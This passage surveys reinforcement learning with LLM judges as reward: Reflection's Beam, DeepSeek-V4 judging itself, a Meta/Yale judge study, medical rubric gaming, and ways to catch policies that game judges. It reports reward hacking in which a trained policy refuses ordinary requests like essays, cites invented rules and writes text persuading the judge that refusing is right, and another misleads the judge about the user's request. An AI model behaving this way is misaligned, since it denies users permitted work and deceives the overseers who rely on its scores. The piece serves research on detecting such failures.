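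The three-knockout version led after the first epoch and fell below the all-pairs version after the second, while the four-knockout version did the opposite. Because each score comes from one training run and neighbouring settings swing this much, the best score is weak evidence that its setting is better. The advantage of comparing answers over scoring them individually looks firmer, although GDPO, a pointwise method that standardises different parts of the reward separately, matched the all-pairs version at 50.7 after two epochs.

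### Judges in Beam and DeepSeek-V4

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a judge in unusual detail. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. To make it more helpful in conversation, Reflection trained it with GRPO and a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed anchor. The judge's rubric has nine attributes: safety, correctness, following constraints, understanding the user's intent, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. The judge gives one of five verdicts, from strongly against the policy's answer to strongly for it, and the training procedure maps that verdict to a reward between 0 and 1.

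Reflection also tried pointwise scores, but with these each group's rewards covered only about a quarter of the available range. Probabilities taken directly from the judge's output instead gave nearly the maximum reward for marginal differences.

The policy had nothing to learn from weak anchors even at the start of training, and it surpassed anchors from mid-sized models before training ended. Reflection therefore generated candidates for each prompt with several models and kept the first one, in a set order of preference, that was factually accurate and up to date.

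For each prompt, the policy's answers come first in every comparison or second in every comparison. Suppose the judge adds 0.1 to the reward of whichever response comes first. If the policy's answers all come first, every reward in the group rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. Reflection concludes that position bias cancels without extra computation, but it cancels fully only if the bias is the same for every answer. Position affects judges' decisions most when two responses are close in quality, so a mediocre answer may gain more from coming first than an excellent one does.

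The judge also rated longer answers higher, so Reflection subtracted a penalty that grew with length. The model also learned to ask needless follow-up questions in ordinary conversation because other training tasks required it to question a simulated user. Reflection added two graders, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content, and multiplied the preference reward by their penalties. Each penalty's weight depended on how often people agreed with the grader.

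With the first training recipe, performance in Reflection's internal comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. With a second recipe, which used stronger judges and anchors, performance levelled off early. The third recipe fixed the reward hacks that Reflection had found by then, and performance rose throughout training.

A separate judge, calibrated on human preferences, predicted that the finished model, Beam, would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM 5.2, another open-weight model. Human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. The implied win rate before reinforcement learning was about 37%, so training seems to have helped a lot, although Beam also learned from a second teacher trained for coding and reasoning. The agreement to within 0.2 points must be partly luck, because with 300 prompts, about the size of Reflection's regular rating rounds, a measured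 win rate of 56% could easily be off by five or six points.

DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4 to act as its own judge on tasks that a program can't check. The policy uses rubrics to help score its answers, and reinforcement learning improves its answering and judging together. According to DeepSeek, this gives highly robust scores and needs few human labels.

Using the policy as its own judge is attractive because the judge improves whenever the policy does, but the judge also shares the policy's blind spots. If the model has wrongly learned that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, it may give that advice and then approve it. The report claims that the judge is robust but gives no measurements of it.

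### The Meta and Yale experiment

The March 2026 study by Liu and colleagues is the most thorough test of reasoning judges as a source of reward. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, a stand-in for human preference, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies with the smaller judges and had the reference judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. A policy is exploiting its own judge if that judge's scores rise while the reference judge's scores fall.

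The judges that scored answers without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges had up to 8 billion and were trained first by distillation from the reference judge's reasoning and then with GRPO. The three policies started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. A full run took 1,200 steps and about 120 hours. It used 32 GPUs for the policy, and runs with a reasoning judge used another 32 for the judge.

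Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the reference judge's score rose and then fell. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the largest judge.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, still got worse, though less severely. Judged by the scores alone, this would be a clear success for reasoning judges.

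The researchers then read more than 100 late-run outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay. It cited rules that didn't exist and added text telling the judge that refusing was the right response. The reference judge accepted the invented rules and gave these refusals high scores.

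The judge's instructions already required it to treat answers crafted to get a high score as very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's hard technical prompts, it scored 39.1%, about the same as Qwen3 32B. The other two policies scored lower on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to their different starting models.

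A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored even higher, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts after Arena-Hard's correction for style. It misled GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for. Without the style correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, so controlling for length and formatting left most of the undeserved credit in place.

### Distillation, rubrics and reasoning effort

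Liu and colleagues varied the judge to find out why the reasoning judges behaved differently. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on answers that neither had influenced, and how the reference judge's score for a policy changed when the policy trained with that judge. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's score of the policies |
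|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Hacking, as without reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Hacking, as without reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Severe hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |
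| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | Rises to a high level |

Three of these judges have almost the same agreement, at about 86, and led to three different results. The judge with the highest agreement of all, the one with rubrics, led to hacking. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement on a fixed test set would have had no warning. (The study gives exactly 85.99 for two of the judges, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

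The reference judge wrote the rubrics, one for each prompt. They raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only two points after training. The rubrics were evidently not enough to stop the policy from producing answers that the judge overrated.

Distillation mattered much more. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge lost less than a point of agreement, but the policies trained with it no longer scored well with the reference judge. Policies also scored better with the reference judge when the judge used to train them reasoned more. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. Effort wasn't the only difference, because the low-effort judge had fewer training examples (125,000 against about 164,000). A high-effort judge also had more of the reference judge's reasoning to imitate.

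Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising the reasoning process can be critical, but the inspected outputs suggest a less encouraging explanation for the same results. A judge that only learns scores has its own weaknesses, so a policy that exploits them gets lower scores from the reference judge. A judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, in which case a policy that exploits them scores well with both. This would explain why distillation was essential, but it is only an inference, because nobody tested whether the non-distilled judges would have rejected the refusals.

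If so, the reasoning judges did what the researchers trained them to do, and the weak part of the experiment was the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. The same method might have produced good answers with a reference judge that was harder to fool. The non-reasoning judges did have one practical advantage, because the reference judge's falling score made it obvious that their policies had failed.

Beam is better evidence that a judge can improve a policy, because people made the final comparison, whereas other gains were measured by model graders. Hu and colleagues reported a large gain in creative writing on Arena-Hard, the same kind of test on which a policy that refused to write anything scored 89.6%. Their gain may well be real, but someone would have to read the answers to find out.

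### Losses outside the reward

A policy can also get worse without deceiving the judge, because the judge's scores leave out something that matters. This happened in an experimental branch of Gnani.AI's model for English and Indian languages, which was trained against a 26-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The model gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but lost between 24 and 38 points on questions that require a short answer from a passage.

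Most of the right answers were still there, but the model had started to put them in full sentences. This added a median of 9 to 17 tokens, and the F1 score on these tests penalises every extra word. If the correct answer has three words and the model adds twelve, recall is 1 but precision is 3/15, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.33. Some users would prefer the full sentence, but the short answer is better for a program that reads it into a form.

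Translation suffered more seriously. The model used the right script in 98.6% of translations into English before this training but only 24.5% afterward, often copying out the original instead. This happened even though the reward included a term for consistent script. The regressions were already present at step 20, the checkpoint the team chose to limit drift, so stopping a little earlier would probably not have avoided them.

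The length of the model's hidden reasoning, which the judge never saw, was a separate problem. The team first gave a bonus to the shortest reasoning in each group, and average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved. Rewarding a target length instead still cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered competition mathematics scores by more than 25 points. The version that worked penalised only the part of the reasoning that went beyond a generous limit.

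An attempt to mix in checkable tasks failed because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward. The team scored 70% of prompts with the judge and 30% with a program that checked mathematics and multiple-choice answers. The model answered many of the checkable problems correctly every time or incorrectly every time, so the training procedure discarded 35 to 49% of the checkable groups. It kept every group scored by the judge, since the judge had to rank the answers. The model therefore trained on about 80% judged prompts and 20% checkable ones.

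The rubric itself can produce a similar loss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria and added up the weights of those the answer met. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on held-out criteria written by doctors.

A weighted sum can give the worse of two answers a higher score. A rubric for a feverish baby might have five equally weighted items: send the parents to a doctor at once, ask the baby's age, ask how they took the temperature, advise fluids, and suggest a follow-up. An answer that does everything except send them to a doctor scores 0.8. One that sends them to a doctor and asks both questions, but leaves out the rest, scores 0.6. The first answer is worse, but GRPO would reinforce it. The study's trained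 policy answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria and gives credit only for a complete group. If the referral and the two questions form one group worth 0.6, and fluids and follow-up form another worth 0.4, the first answer drops to 0.4 and the second keeps its 0.6. A group also loses its credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. Using ProRubric in training raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, with 35.0 on the other criteria. The untrained model still scored much higher on the doctors' criteria, at 54.1, but met fewer of the others.

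DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not clinicians, applied the criteria in all of these tests. But it scored the same answers on both lists, so the opposite results must come from differences between the lists' criteria.

### Catching a policy that games its judge

People found the worst case by reading the policy's answers, after a rewritten prompt, a benchmark and a much larger judge had all failed to reveal it. Reading also takes little effort when the problem is widespread. If a trick appears in 5% of answers, a reader who samples 100 at random has a 99% chance of seeing it. For a trick in 1% of answers, the chance is 63%. Timing matters as much as sample size, because the Llama policy's reference score rose sharply only after 700 steps or more, and anyone who had inspected it at step 500 might have found nothing wrong.

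Regrading with a different judge is a weaker check. GPT-4.1 had a different developer, instructions and verdict format from the judges used in the Meta and Yale training, but was still fooled. Yang and colleagues regraded their policies with a newer Qwen model, and all of the tournament versions they retested kept their lead over the other methods. Their regrading rules out a trick that works only on the training judge, but not one that works on both judges.

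Two judges can also disagree too much for either to be useful. In the medical experiment, judges from two developers compared pairs of answers without a rubric, and both preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. But on science questions, one judge preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Changing the criteria revealed more than changing the judge, since the fall on the doctors' list appeared even with the same judge.

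Early stopping works if some trustworthy measure starts to fall before the answers become bad. When policies were trained with non-reasoning judges, the reference judge's score had a clear peak, and a developer with such a reference could have kept the model from that point. There was no such peak with reasoning judges, because the reference judge gave high scores to the answers those policies learned to produce. Stopping before step 700 might have prevented the bad answers, but a developer would have had to read the later outputs to know that.

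Some problems can be found before training by editing a model's answers and measuring how the reward changes, which gives a strong hint of what the policy will learn. The medical study did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Merely naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while removing the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase.

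Reflection went a step further and forecast how behaviours would spread during training. If a share π of the answers show some behaviour, and L is the log-odds of that share, log(π/(1 − π)), then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

Here g is how far the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group, and κη is a constant that Reflection fitted once, on a single run. A behaviour spreads if g is positive and dies out if g is negative. A rewarded behaviour spreads fastest when half the answers show it. When only 1% do, its log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly, so a rewarded trick can stay rare for a long time before it becomes common. Measurements from a few dozen groups at the start predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink. The method can't forecast a trick that the model hasn't yet tried, so it is less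 useful against something like the invented rules.

Damage from judge training can sometimes be reversed. The Gnani.AI team used the model from before judge training as a teacher, and trained the later model to match its word probabilities on mathematics and multiple-choice prompts. This recovered 81% of the losses on the six tests whose scores had fallen most, and kept all of the MMLU-Pro gain and about three-quarters of the gains in code and mathematics. It also lowered some scores that had needed no repair, including an instruction-following score that fell by 2.6 points. The method only works if the developer notices the loss and has an earlier model that behaves well.

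Retraining the judge addresses the cause if the new labels come from people and cover the policy's latest answers. Reflection collected such labels every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair, or at least 1,000 human judgments a round. The annotators appeared to value coverage most while the answers were weak, and to give focus more weight once the answers had become thorough. A judge calibrated only at the start would have kept rewarding coverage after people began to find the answers too long.
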